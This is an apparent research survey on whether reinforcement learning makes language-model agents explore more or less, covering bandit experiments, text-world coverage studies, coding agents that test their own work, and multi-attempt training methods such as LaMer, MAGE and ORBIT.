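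If agents are holding back on purpose, they should use the note often with or without permission, but use the solution much more when permitted. If they are overlooking surprises, they should use both rarely, and permission should make little difference. A ban on ready-made solutions, like the one Ludwig and colleagues tested, would be much less informative here, because agents that already ignore the solution would keep ignoring it under either explanation.

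## Does rewarding task success encourage exploration or suppress it?

Training that rewards only task success has made some models explore more and others less. The effect seems to depend on how much a model explored before training and whether exploring helped it earn the reward. Both increases and decreases are easiest to see in bandit tasks, where a model's choices directly show how much it explores.

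### Bandits

In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models without special training mostly failed to explore. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 gave up on the best option early in more than 60% of long games. The only combination that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted at the need to explore, summarised how often each option had been chosen and its average reward, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It earned about as much as Thompson sampling. When the prompt listed every past round instead of a summary, GPT-4 failed again, even with the hint and the reasoning.

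Those models are obsolete, but newer ones still have trouble with related problems. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that agents misallocate their measurements when the results are noisy. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. The prompt didn't mention measurement error or the option of repeating a measurement, so the result describes what these models do with little or no reasoning and no hints. Small models can do worse, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) dropped models with 8 billion parameters because they explored too little.

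In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), Chen and colleagues asked what training changes. They used two Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and games with five options and 50 rounds. The prompt summarised past results, called the game a bandit problem and asked which option to choose next. It didn't suggest exploring, though the word "bandit" may have reminded the models of standard algorithms. The study compared four kinds of training:

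- *Payoff reward:* reinforcement learning on the game's own noisy payoffs.
- *Regret-based reward:* reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the best option, 0 for the worst and something in between for the rest.
- *Imitation reward:* reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for making the same choice as UCB and 0 for any other choice.
- *Worked examples:* supervised training on about 32,000 of UCB's decisions, with the calculations written out.

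The payoff reward is task-only reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The regret-based reward also depends only on how good a choice was, but it uses the options' true average payoffs $\mu$, which the agent can't see:

$$\tilde r_t=\frac{\mu_{a_t}-\min_i\mu_i}{\mu^{*}-\min_i\mu_i}.$$

This removes the luck from the reward, so the algorithm can tell more easily which choices were good.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model in 64 new games of the kind it was trained on, extended to 300 rounds. "Greedy choices" are those where the model picked the option with the best average so far.

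| Agent | Average payoff per round | Best option chosen | Greedy choices, first 50 rounds | Never chose the best option after round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.79 | 63% | 49% | 0% |
| Payoff reward | 1.01 | 80% | 78% | 1.6% |
| Regret-based reward | 1.01 | 81% | 84% | 3.1% |
| Imitation reward | 1.05 | 86% | 85% | 7.8% |
| Worked examples | 1.05 | 81% | 84% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 83% | 3.1% |
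| Greedy algorithm | 1.01 | 72% | 90% | 25% |

Because every agent faced the same 64 games, a difference in average payoff is also roughly a difference in regret. The payoff reward added 0.22 per round, which reduces regret over 300 rounds by about

$$300\times(1.01-0.79)=66.$$

The imitation reward reduced it by about 78, slightly more than the gap of 75 between the original model and UCB. On average, then, the model trained to imitate UCB did at least as well as UCB itself.

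The original model made greedy choices in only half of the first 50 rounds, so it explored too much. Training removed much of this exploration, and most of what it removed was wasteful. But training also led some agents to abandon the best option permanently. Chen and colleagues conclude that trained agents are more prone to this failure than the original model, but they base this on few failures. The rates of 1.6% and 7.8% correspond to one and five games out of 64. The agent trained on payoffs alone failed in one game and UCB failed in two. Counting from round 150, each failed in three. The evidence of harmful greediness is stronger for the agents that learned from UCB than for the agent trained on payoffs alone.

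The smaller model, by contrast, explored more after training. Before training, 86% of its choices in the first 50 rounds were greedy, and in 12.5% of games it never returned to the best option after round 50. The payoff reward lowered these figures to 81% and 6%, and the regret-based reward to 78% and 0%. Average payoffs rose from 0.43 to 0.69 with the payoff reward and 0.75 with the regret-based reward, still well below UCB's. Schmied and colleagues also began with greedy models, and reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning made them explore more in bandits and tic-tac-toe. The same kind of reward can therefore increase or reduce exploration, depending on whether the model initially explores too little or too much.

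### How the trained policies became greedy

With the imitation reward, the agent could earn most of the reward without exploring as UCB does. UCB makes greedy choices in 83% of the first 50 rounds and 95% of all 300, because its uncertainty shrinks as results accumulate. An agent that always picks the option with the best average result will therefore usually match UCB. Training also counted only the match in the current round, so the agent gained nothing from an exploratory choice that would have helped later.

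Early in training, the model often wrote down the correct UCB formula but got the logarithms and square roots wrong. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm then penalised the formula for these arithmetic errors. The model eventually settled on the simpler, greedier formula described earlier.

The agent trained on payoffs got credit for later rounds, but each round of delay reduced that credit by 5%, so a payoff 14 rounds away counted for about half. Training games also ended after 50 rounds. This training presumably does little to discourage a mistake that still lowers the agent's payoffs in round 200.

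The learned policies nevertheless carried over to several new conditions. They kept improving up to round 300, although the training games had only 50 rounds. With ten options instead of five, the original 7-billion-parameter model soon stopped improving, but the trained agents did not. Agents trained on games with continuous payoffs could also play games with payoffs of 0 or 1, and vice versa. After this switch, the agents whose rewards were based on payoffs or regret were less reliable than the one trained with the imitation reward.

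The agents did badly when the payoffs became noisier but the differences between the options did not grow. Finding the best option takes longer in such games, and the agents committed to an option too soon. The agent trained on raw payoffs did slightly better in these games. Like the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on slot machines in 2016, these agents had learned a strategy suited to the difficulty of the games they trained on.

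The agent trained on worked examples had a different weakness. When trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1, it failed in games with negative payoffs because it added and subtracted them incorrectly. In one such game, it calculated a value for every option but failed to choose the highest-valued one 78% of the time. Lowering all the payoffs by 1 increased this failure rate to 89%, and raising them by 1 reduced it to 44%. A model can therefore learn to write out an exploration method without being able to apply it to unfamiliar numbers.

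### Exploring on request after task training

Bandits have only a few options, and the agent knows what they are. In *Look Before You Leap* (2026), Ye and colleagues studied worlds that an agent has to discover. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B in three text-based environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments), and TextCraft (gathering materials and making things from them). Rewarding only task completion raised average success from 25% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 74% for Qwen3-4B.

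The same training lowered the agents' coverage when they explored with no task. On average, coverage fell from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B.

| Model and environment | Steps taken, before and after training | Coverage, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 36.8 → 11.8 | 19.3% → 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ScienceWorld | 63.4 → 7.4 | 32.1% → 15.4% |
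| Qwen2.5-7B, TextCraft | 50.8 → 8.7 | 15.2% → 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 19.2 → 35.5 | 35.5% → 32.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 87.8 → 43.4 | 29.3% → 12.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, TextCraft | 21.9 → 14.5 | 20.6% → 10.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B mainly stopped sooner. In ScienceWorld it took about an eighth as many steps as before but still found half as much, so it discovered more per step, though early steps are usually the most productive. Qwen3-4B in ALFWorld is a better example of poor exploration because it took almost twice as many steps and found slightly less.

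These figures measure exploration on request. The prompt called the model a curious agent, told it to "fully understand the environment through systematic exploration", and warned it not to skip anything that seemed obvious. Under this prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 89.5% coverage and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3%. Opus's exploration was also useful, since its notes raised the success rate of a separate agent, an untrained Qwen3-4B, by 8.6 percentage points. This is good evidence that Opus can explore, but not that it would explore unprompted before an ordinary task.

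The same limit applies to the drop in the Qwen models. Task training may have weakened their ability to explore, or it may have made them bad at responding to a prompt without a task. In one published run, a task-trained agent received a description of a bedroom and immediately answered "done". It then wrote in its notes that it needed to explore the environment to learn more. That looks more like a habit of finishing quickly than an inability to explore. Neither explanation implies that the models explore less while working on tasks. The researchers didn't compare exploration during tasks before and after task-only training.

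### Rewarding exploration directly

In the mixed training described earlier, Ye and colleagues rewarded one run for coverage for every five they rewarded for completing a task. Their comparison of mixed and task-only training on ordinary tasks is more informative about unprompted behaviour, because the agents had no separate exploration phase before starting the task.

With the mixed training, average success was 77.2% for Qwen3-4B and 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, both about three points higher than with task-only training. In failed runs, information-seeking actions made up 1.0% of actions after task-only training and 7.5% after mixed training. The rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%, and the rate of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%.

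Those differences are large, but the two agents did not fail at the same tasks. The agent with mixed training failed less often, and the tasks it still failed may have given it more opportunities to investigate or recover. Comparing both agents on the same tasks, whether they succeeded or failed, would avoid this problem.

The best mixture contained much more task practice than exploration. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded 84.6% of the time after task-only training, 90.5% with five task runs per exploration run, and 60.9% with ten exploration runs per task run. Training on exploration alone still raised its average success across the three environments from 23.4% to 48.7%, even though it earned no reward for completing tasks. Some of that gain may come from memorized commands and rules rather than a habit of exploring. An agent that explores the same three environments for 300 training steps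 can store this information in its weights and will then need to explore less at test time.

Ye and colleagues tested agents in altered versions of ALFWorld, where they moved objects, changed what an agent had to do before an action would work, or added similar objects as distractions. The task-only agent's performance fell substantially, while the mixed-training agent's fell less. Remembering locations would not have helped the mixed-training agent find the moved objects, so it had probably learned something about how to cope with a changed environment.

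A smaller change to the reward can also affect exploration. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same games and penalised one for getting observations it had already seen. About two-thirds of the penalised agent's information-gathering actions revealed something new, compared with just over 40% for the other agent. The penalised agent also finished in fewer actions. The comparison used one training run per agent, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

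Rewards for coverage or novelty still encourage an agent to explore when it already knows enough. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu et al., 2026) surveys more selective methods. One method compares a model's results with and without a search tool and uses the difference to teach the model when a search is worthwhile.

### Agents that learned to test their own work

The strongest evidence that rewarding success can encourage experimentation comes from programming. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two systems for programming contests. For the first, o1-ioi, engineers designed a testing procedure. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on random inputs it had also generated, grouped those with the same outputs and chose which to submit. For a later model, o3, OpenAI dropped this procedure and relied on further reinforcement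 learning.

o3 often tested its programs in a way that partly replaced the engineers' procedure. When a fast solution was hard to verify, it wrote a second, slower program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' answers on small inputs. In the published example, it checked strings of up to four letters and found no mismatch. The slow program was useless as a contest entry, so o3 wrote it only for the information. OpenAI reports that o3 refined its approach in response to such checks. This behavior comes close to meeting all three conditions for a deliberate probe.

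OpenAI says the prompts contained the problem, its constraints and any sample tests, and mentions no request to write a second program. It attributes the strategy to reinforcement learning but doesn't say how often the model used it before that training, or exactly what the training rewarded. Human contestants commonly check fast programs against slow ones, and o3's training text probably included descriptions of the technique. Reinforcement learning may have made o3 use a known technique habitually, which would still be an important effect, but different from inventing the technique.

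Two studies of coding agents measured how such habits change during training. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues at Xiaomi, 2026) trained the company's MiMo-V2.5 model on 5,545 tasks from 3,185 software projects. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,699 tasks. Both gave a reward of 1 if the finished code passed hidden tests and 0 if it didn't.

| Study | Behaviour | Early in training | Late in training |
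|---|---|---|---|
| *CodeMidas* | Reads and searches before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| *CodeMidas* | Different checks run after the last edit | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| *LEGO-RL* | Files examined before the first edit | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| *LEGO-RL* | Attempts that reread an edited file | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| *LEGO-RL* | Attempts that ran the project's tests | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| *LEGO-RL* | Attempts that reproduced the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
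| *LEGO-RL* | Attempts that succeeded after a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |

Reproducing a failure is the behaviour most like the empty call that opened the discussion of experimentation. The agent runs something it expects to fail because seeing how it fails will help with the repair. This behaviour became more common without being rewarded directly, but it was still absent from nearly nine in ten attempts. Recovery from failed commands barely changed, so this agent learned to check its work more than to deal with errors.

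The scaffold's instructions may have prompted some of these steps. The instructions are unlikely to explain the increases, since the researchers changed the model's weights and kept the scaffold the same. But the table's figures for *LEGO-RL* come from a single scaffold, OpenHands. The same training lengthened the agent's attempts much less in another scaffold, Claude Code.

The changes in *CodeMidas* carried over to tasks outside the training set. The number of reads and searches before the first edit rose from 23 to 36 on SWE-bench Pro and from 12 to 17 on Terminal-Bench. On ProgramBench, where agents build whole programs, it rose from 56 to 84 while total turns fell from 155 to 123, possibly because the extra investigation saved work later.

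It is harder to show that the extra exploration caused the better results. When Xiaomi's researchers compared attempts at the same task at the same stage of training, attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often. Attempts with more reading and searching succeeded only 0.7 points more often, which was within the margin of error. An agent may read more only because training has made all its attempts longer.

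Other studies give further reasons not to treat activity as exploration. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), reinforcement learning led an agent to use more tools and correct itself more often, but the trained agent's run was shorter in 8 of 30 paired comparisons. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), an agent that searches for medical information earned more reward while its responses became shorter, apparently because it made fewer redundant searches. In Du and colleagues' study, the agent solved more tasks, but the share of test attempts that ran out of budget while stuck in a loop rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

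### Why the results differ

No experiment here isolates why task rewards increased exploration in the coding agents but reduced coverage in the text-based worlds, so the explanation below is an inference from comparing the two settings.

Whether rewarding task success encourages exploration probably depends partly on whether the agent can use what it finds within the same attempt. A coding agent that finds the right file or exposes a bug can act on it and is then more likely to pass the hidden tests. *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026) fits this pattern. During reinforcement learning on questions about three-dimensional scenes, the model's average number of interactions per question rose from about 3.3 to 8.3. Supervised and reinforcement training together improved results by 0.6% on the questions that required the least searching and by 16.3% on those that required the most.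 In Ye and colleagues' coverage test, by contrast, the agent had no task, so nothing it found could help it earn the kind of reward it had trained on. Task-only training doesn't reward such exploration, just as it doesn't reward the empty call that uses up an attempt.

The other likely factor is whether an agent could succeed by remembering its training tasks. Xiaomi's agent encountered thousands of unfamiliar projects and had to find out how each was organised. A household game like ALFWorld repeats the same commands and many of the same arrangements. If the mug is nearly always on the counter, an agent that goes straight there will get as much reward as one that looks around first, and will often finish sooner. The task-only agent's performance dropped when Ye and colleagues altered ALFWorld, which suggests that it had relied on such routines.

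Memorised routines can't be the whole explanation, though. After task-only training, Qwen2.5-7B completed 94% of tasks in ALFWorld but only 44% in ScienceWorld, yet its coverage fell more in ScienceWorld. It failed too often there to have memorised the routines it needed. The habit of ending runs early may have mattered more in that environment.

Reward also can't strengthen a behaviour that never leads to success. Several of these studies used an algorithm that has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that group. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using very small models in a puzzle world where a familiar rule stops working. When the right action was rare, the model in each training run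 learned it everywhere or not at all. The chance of learning it was about even when the expected number of groups in which the action succeeded during training was 35.

Suppose an agent makes a successful probe in 1% of attempts, and each group has eight attempts. The chance that a group contains at least one is

$$1-0.99^{8}\approx0.077,$$

so the agent would need about 450 groups to reach 35. If the probe succeeds in only 0.1% of attempts, it would need about 4,400. The threshold itself varies with the model and the training settings, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show how two similar models could end up with opposite habits. A model that already tests its code now and then gives the algorithm something to reinforce, while a model that almost never investigates may learn to succeed without it.

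The coding agents were also larger and newer than the models Ye and colleagues trained, and researchers measured their behavior during tasks, not during free exploration. Either difference could account for part of the contrast. If access to useful information and task variety are what matter, then task-only training in a version of ALFWorld that rearranges every house should make even a small model look around more during its chores, though it might still answer "done" when asked to explore without a purpose.

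## Can training over repeated attempts teach a strategy that transfers?

Scoring several linked attempts together can reward an agent for sacrificing an early one to gain information. Researchers have trained language models this way several times since late 2025. The trained agents recover from failure much better than ordinary ones, and some of this improvement carries over to new tasks. There is much less evidence that they gather information on purpose.

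### How LaMer works

Jiang and colleagues call their method LaMer. It resembles the early work on recurrent networks, except that the agent carries information from one attempt to the next as text. They released it in December 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. For each training task:

1. The agent makes a first attempt. If it succeeds, the series ends.
2. If it fails, a prompt asks it to identify its mistakes and write an improved plan.
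3. The task restarts from the same initial state. The agent tries again, with the record of the failed attempt and its own reflection in its input.
4. After a second failure, it reflects once more and makes a third and final attempt.
5. The training algorithm credits each action with the reward from its own attempt, plus a discounted share of the reward from later attempts.

For the action at step $t$ of attempt $n$, counting attempts from 0, the credit is

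$$G_{n,t}=w_{n,t}+\sum_{k=n+1}^{N-1}\delta^{\,k-n}\,w_{k,0}.$$

Here $N=3$ is the maximum number of attempts, and $w_{n,t}$ is the total reward from step $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, discounted for each step of delay as in ordinary training. Similarly, $w_{k,0}$ is the discounted total for the whole of a later attempt $k$. The discount between attempts, $\delta$, is 0.6 by default.

The reward is 10 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent fails twice and then succeeds, the actions in the third attempt get a credit of 10, those in the second get 6 and those in the first get 3.6, ignoring the discount within attempts. Ordinary training would give the first two attempts no credit. The reflections also get credit from the attempt that follows them, so training shapes them as well as the actions.

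Useful and useless actions in a failed attempt get about the same credit, so the algorithm compares eight series of attempts on each task to tell them apart. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues ran ordinary training with 24 independent attempts at each task, so both methods used about the same number of attempts per update. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a series have to run one after another.

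### First and later attempts

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B separately in three environments. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck against walls. In MineSweeper, the player opens safe cells and loses by hitting a hidden mine. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, the agent has to find a product that matches a request. The table compares LaMer with GiGPO, the strongest ordinary method they tried, which LaMer also uses to update the weights.

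| Environment and training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within two | Solved within three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban, LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper, LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop, LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Within three attempts, LaMer beats ordinary training by about 12 percentage points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. The abstract of Jiang and colleagues' paper swaps the last two figures, but the results table supports the order given here. On the first attempt, LaMer is about level on Sokoban but behind by 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on Webshop, so ordinary training is better for those two environments if the agent gets only one attempt.

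The difference is clearest after a failure. When LaMer failed a MineSweeper board the first time, it solved the board on the second attempt 40% of the time, compared with 6% for the ordinary agent after its own failures. The rates were 52% and 5% on Webshop, and 17% and 3% on Sokoban.

### What the gain consists of

An agent that fails on its first attempt can succeed on its second simply because it gets another try. Success is more likely if the agent guesses differently each time, and more likely still if it remembers what went wrong. All of this can happen without the agent deliberately using its first attempt to gather information.

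The ordinary agent gained surprisingly little from trying again. If it had a 52% chance on every MineSweeper board and its attempts were independent, it would solve

$$1-0.48^{3}\approx89\%$$

of boards within three attempts, but it solved only 55%. Part of the shortfall must come from some boards being harder than others. The rest probably comes from the agent repeating itself. Jiang and colleagues ran each agent many times on the same tasks and measured how varied its sequences of moves were. The untrained model varied most, the ordinary agent least, and LaMer came in between. A training method that merely stopped the agent from repeating itself would therefore close some of the gap.

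The same problem occurs outside games. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), which applies linked attempts to agents that search for information, notes that parallel attempts at a question can all arrive at the same wrong answer. In *ReAPO*, Dao, Morton-Ferguson and colleagues (2026) had models retry mathematics and science problems after showing them their wrong answer and telling them to "try something else". Even without further training, the base model needed substantially fewer attempts than with independent sampling to reach a given chance of at least one correct answer.

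Dao and colleagues trained on such retries without giving a failed answer any credit for a later success. The training still improved first answers. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 13.7%, compared with 11.5% after ordinary training. This scheme cannot reward an attempt made deliberately to gain information, and a model can learn little from a wrong answer in mathematics except that it is wrong. Linked attempts can evidently improve training for reasons unrelated to information gathering.

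LaMer leads the ordinary agents in the table partly because those agents had no access to their earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues supplied the earlier attempts and reflections, the agents' success within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on Webshop. Memory alone accounts for about a third of LaMer's lead on Sokoban, a quarter on MineSweeper and none on Webshop. The remaining leads of 8 points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 15 on Webshop come from the training. Reflecting after failures barely changed the untrained model's success rates, which were 12.1%, 9.8% and 3.5% in the three environments with reflection and 12.9%, 8.6% and 2.3% without it.

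Sokoban gives another reason to doubt that the agent is deliberately gathering information, because it can see the whole board and has the rules in its prompt. An attempt can show that a plan gets a box stuck, but the agent could have worked that out beforehand. LaMer's gain comes more from correcting bad plans than from finding hidden facts. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the Sokoban experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, most of the gain came before the agent had any failure to learn from. LaMer solved 17.6% of puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 5.9% for ordinary training, and two more attempts added less than three percentage points.

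They also varied what the agent could read about its earlier attempts:

| What the agent could read | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of actions and results only | 34.8% | 69.5% | 89.3% |
| Reflections only | 56.4% | 80.5% | 92.8% |
| Both | 55.9% | 74.4% | 89.1% |

LaMer without written reflections did worse than ordinary training on Sokoban. It still did much better than ordinary training in the other two environments, so the reflections aren't essential to the method. The agents did best with reflections alone, perhaps because a short plan is easier to follow than a full record of earlier attempts.

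The reflections are not always sound. In one published MineSweeper example, the agent plans to open cells in areas with "a higher likelihood of a mine", even though the first mine ends the game. The agent was more likely confused than deliberately hitting mines to locate them, because in the same reflection it states that a cell has no opened neighbours and then uses a clue from one of that cell's opened neighbours.

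### Does credit for later attempts matter?

Varying how much later rewards are discounted is a more direct test of whether an agent explores deliberately, because it changes how much the agent can gain by sacrificing an early attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that a discount factor of 0.6 worked best on Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 on MineSweeper. The higher factor, which gives later rewards more weight, suits MineSweeper because an early attempt can reveal where the mines are. However, crediting early attempts for later success also reinforces accidental variation, so the result doesn't prove that the agent was exploring deliberately.

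Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, ran a sharper comparison. They also trained Qwen3-4B on series of three attempts with written reflections, but rewarded each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If $R_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, counting from 1 this time, and $R_0=0$, the total over $N$ attempts is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(R_n-R_{n-1}\right)=R_N,$$

so only the last attempt counts. The method also discounts later attempts by 0.6, which changes the balance. If the discount works as in LaMer, the actions in the first attempt get a credit of

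$$R_1+0.6(R_2-R_1)+0.36(R_3-R_2)=0.4R_1+0.24R_2+0.36R_3 .$$

LaMer's formula would give $R_1+0.6R_2+0.36R_3$. The first attempt therefore counts nearly three times as much as the third in LaMer, but about the same as the third in MAGE. An agent trained with MAGE gives up less when it uses the first attempt to explore.

Yang and colleagues then removed the credit for later attempts but kept the attempts linked. The agents still improved from one attempt to the next, but they ended with lower success rates. This is fairly good evidence that the credit helps. It also shows that an agent can learn to benefit from earlier attempts without being rewarded for preparing for later ones.

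A third version, which used LaMer's kind of reward, came close to MAGE in the household tasks of ALFWorld (89.8% against 91.4%), but improved by only about 0.8 points across attempts in the online shop. In the main comparison, Yang and colleagues' run of LaMer scored below ordinary training on both Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and the shop (70.3% against 79.7%). Jiang and colleagues had found LaMer well ahead on both. Yang and colleagues let the model reason at length before acting and sometimes counted success over more than three attempts, and researchers often tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. Even so, LaMer's advantage clearly depends on details of the set-up.

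The most direct way to separate gathering information from using it is to give the two jobs to different agents. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) did this with sequences of ten related tasks. In one game, the agent must find a number between 1 and 1,000 by guessing and hearing "higher" or "lower". It isn't told that the answer always comes from the same small set. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept starting from the middle of the range, even after the same answers had come up several times.

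The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on whole sequences, with reward for the total score, and another on single tasks. They then let one agent play the first few tasks and handed the full record to the other. Let $R(X\to Y)$ be the reward after the switch when $X$ plays first and $Y$ takes over. If $L$ is the agent trained on linked tasks, $S$ is the agent trained on single tasks, and $C$ is whichever of them fills the fixed role, then

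$$\text{exploration gain}=\frac{R(L\to C)-R(S\to C)}{R(S\to C)},\qquad
\text{exploitation gain}=\frac{R(C\to L)-R(C\to S)}{R(C\to S)}.$$

In the number game, the exploration gain ranged from 0.7% to 17.4%, depending on when the switch happened and which agent took over. The exploitation gain ranged from 13% to 30%. Training mainly taught the model to use what was already in the record. Better exploration is hard to show in this game, though, because an agent that finds the number has learned what it needs without trying to. Mittal and colleagues report that the balance between the two gains varied in their other games.

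None of these studies compares a LaMer-style agent with an ordinary one that has the same memory and varies its moves just as much, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from deliberate exploration. That share could be small, because the measured contributions of memory, variety and better use of earlier results are large.

### New versions of familiar tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested their trained agents on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines than in training. Agents trained with LaMer outperformed those given ordinary training at every level of difficulty. At the hardest level, their advantage was 10 points on Sokoban and 5 on MineSweeper. On the MineSweeper boards used in training, it had been 19 points.

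Jiang and colleagues trained on four kinds of household task in ALFWorld and held out two: cooling an object before putting it somewhere, and moving two objects instead of one. LaMer succeeded in 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary training. These improvements are large, but the held-out tasks are close to the training tasks. Cooling an object in a fridge takes nearly the same steps as heating it in a microwave, and the training set already included moving a single object. The paper gives one success rate for each kind of task, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came after a failure.

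MAGE's test tasks were similarly close to its training tasks. An agent trained on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes solved 91.4% of puzzles with one box and 46.1% of those with three. In a changed version of the online shop, the agent reached 96.1%, compared with 68.8% for an agent given ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues also tested the agent at tic-tac-toe against a stronger search program than the one in their main tests. The agent's draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100% over the series. They interpret this as adaptation to a new opponent, but a player who knows the game can force a draw against anyone without learning anything about them. The reflection they publish from tic-tac-toe advises the agent to avoid illegal moves and start in the centre, and doesn't mention any weakness in the opponent.

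### Games the model had never played

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used their method, ORBIT, to train Qwen3 models on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, a version of Blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. They tested the models on two games left out of training, finding a way through a maze and Mastermind, where the player guesses a hidden code.

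ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. The agent always gets three attempts at the same problem, reads the full record of earlier attempts, and earns one point for each success, whichever attempt it comes in. There is no separate reflection step. For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same five games with only one attempt per problem. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. "New states" are situations the agent had not reached in its earlier attempts, such as unvisited positions in the maze.

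| Training | Maze, third attempt | Mastermind, third attempt | New states after one failure | New states after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% | 1.64 | 0.94 |
| Single attempts | 45% | 21% | 4.11 | 1.27 |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% | 4.69 | 1.48 |

Mastermind is similar to Wordle, one of the training games. In both, the player makes a guess and learns how many symbols are right and whether they are in the right place. But the copy trained on single attempts had also practised Wordle, and it did slightly worse at Mastermind than the untrained model. Practice at a similar game therefore can't explain ORBIT's result.

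More likely, ORBIT learned to carry feedback from one attempt to the next. The Mastermind code is three different digits from 1 to 6, so there are 120 possibilities. Each attempt allows only three guesses, so an agent that starts afresh each time will often fail, while one that remembers earlier feedback can build on it over nine guesses. But the game already requires guessing, so the agent can collect this information without deliberately exploring.

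The maze is less like the training games, none of which involve finding a route. Here ordinary training produced most of the improvement in success and about four-fifths of the increase in new states after one failure. ORBIT added 10 points to the success rate and about half a new state. The agents also failed on different problems, so such a small difference in exploration is hard to interpret.

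In one published run, the ORBIT agent failed twice, recalled that going up had not worked, and tried going right, which led to the goal. This was a sensible use of experience, but it doesn't count as a deliberate probe, which must offer no direct gain, because the untried corridor was also the agent's best chance of reaching the goal.

In Lin and colleagues' tests, the largest model, Qwen3-14B, matched the average success rate of GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort across the two games. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. For their comparison of model sizes, Lin and colleagues reported the version from the first 100 training steps that did best on the third attempt at the test games, which somewhat inflates the trained models' results.

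Larger ORBIT models improved most on the third attempt. They improved little on the first, and the 14-billion-parameter model sometimes did worse there. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information. Choosing the version with the best third attempt could also produce a similar pattern, because it favours versions that start badly and finish well.

Mittal and colleagues tested transfer at two distances. When they kept the game but changed the hidden pattern, training on linked tasks beat training on single tasks by 26% in total reward, on average over six games. It did slightly worse in one of them, a game about when to accept a candidate. For the more distant test, they trained on three games and tested on a fourth:

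| Test game | Untrained | Trained on the other three games | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.89 |
| Accepting a candidate | 4.76 | 4.84 | 9.54 |

Training on the other games raised the total reward by 14% on average. This gain was between 2% and 25% of the improvement the model made when its training included the test game. Some of the gain may not come from learning across tasks. In number guessing, the agent earned 9% less on the last task than on the first, so it seems to have become better at the individual tasks without improving over the sequence. The model trained on only three games, and a wider range might transfer better.

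### A learning strategy in words

A strategy for learning from failure can be stored in written instructions instead of the weights. *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left all weights unchanged and searched for better instructions. Gemini 3 Flash acted in the environment. After each attempt, GPT-5 read the record and rewrote Gemini's prompt, following general instructions on how to learn from attempts. During training, another step proposed changes to those general instructions and kept a change only if it led to more improvement on a set of validation tasks.

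They tested the final instructions on text adventure games, websites and customer-service tasks from outside the training domains. The score averages success over the attempts, giving later attempts more weight, and its maximum is 1. The comparison that isolates the learned instructions uses the same two models with the instructions left unimproved:

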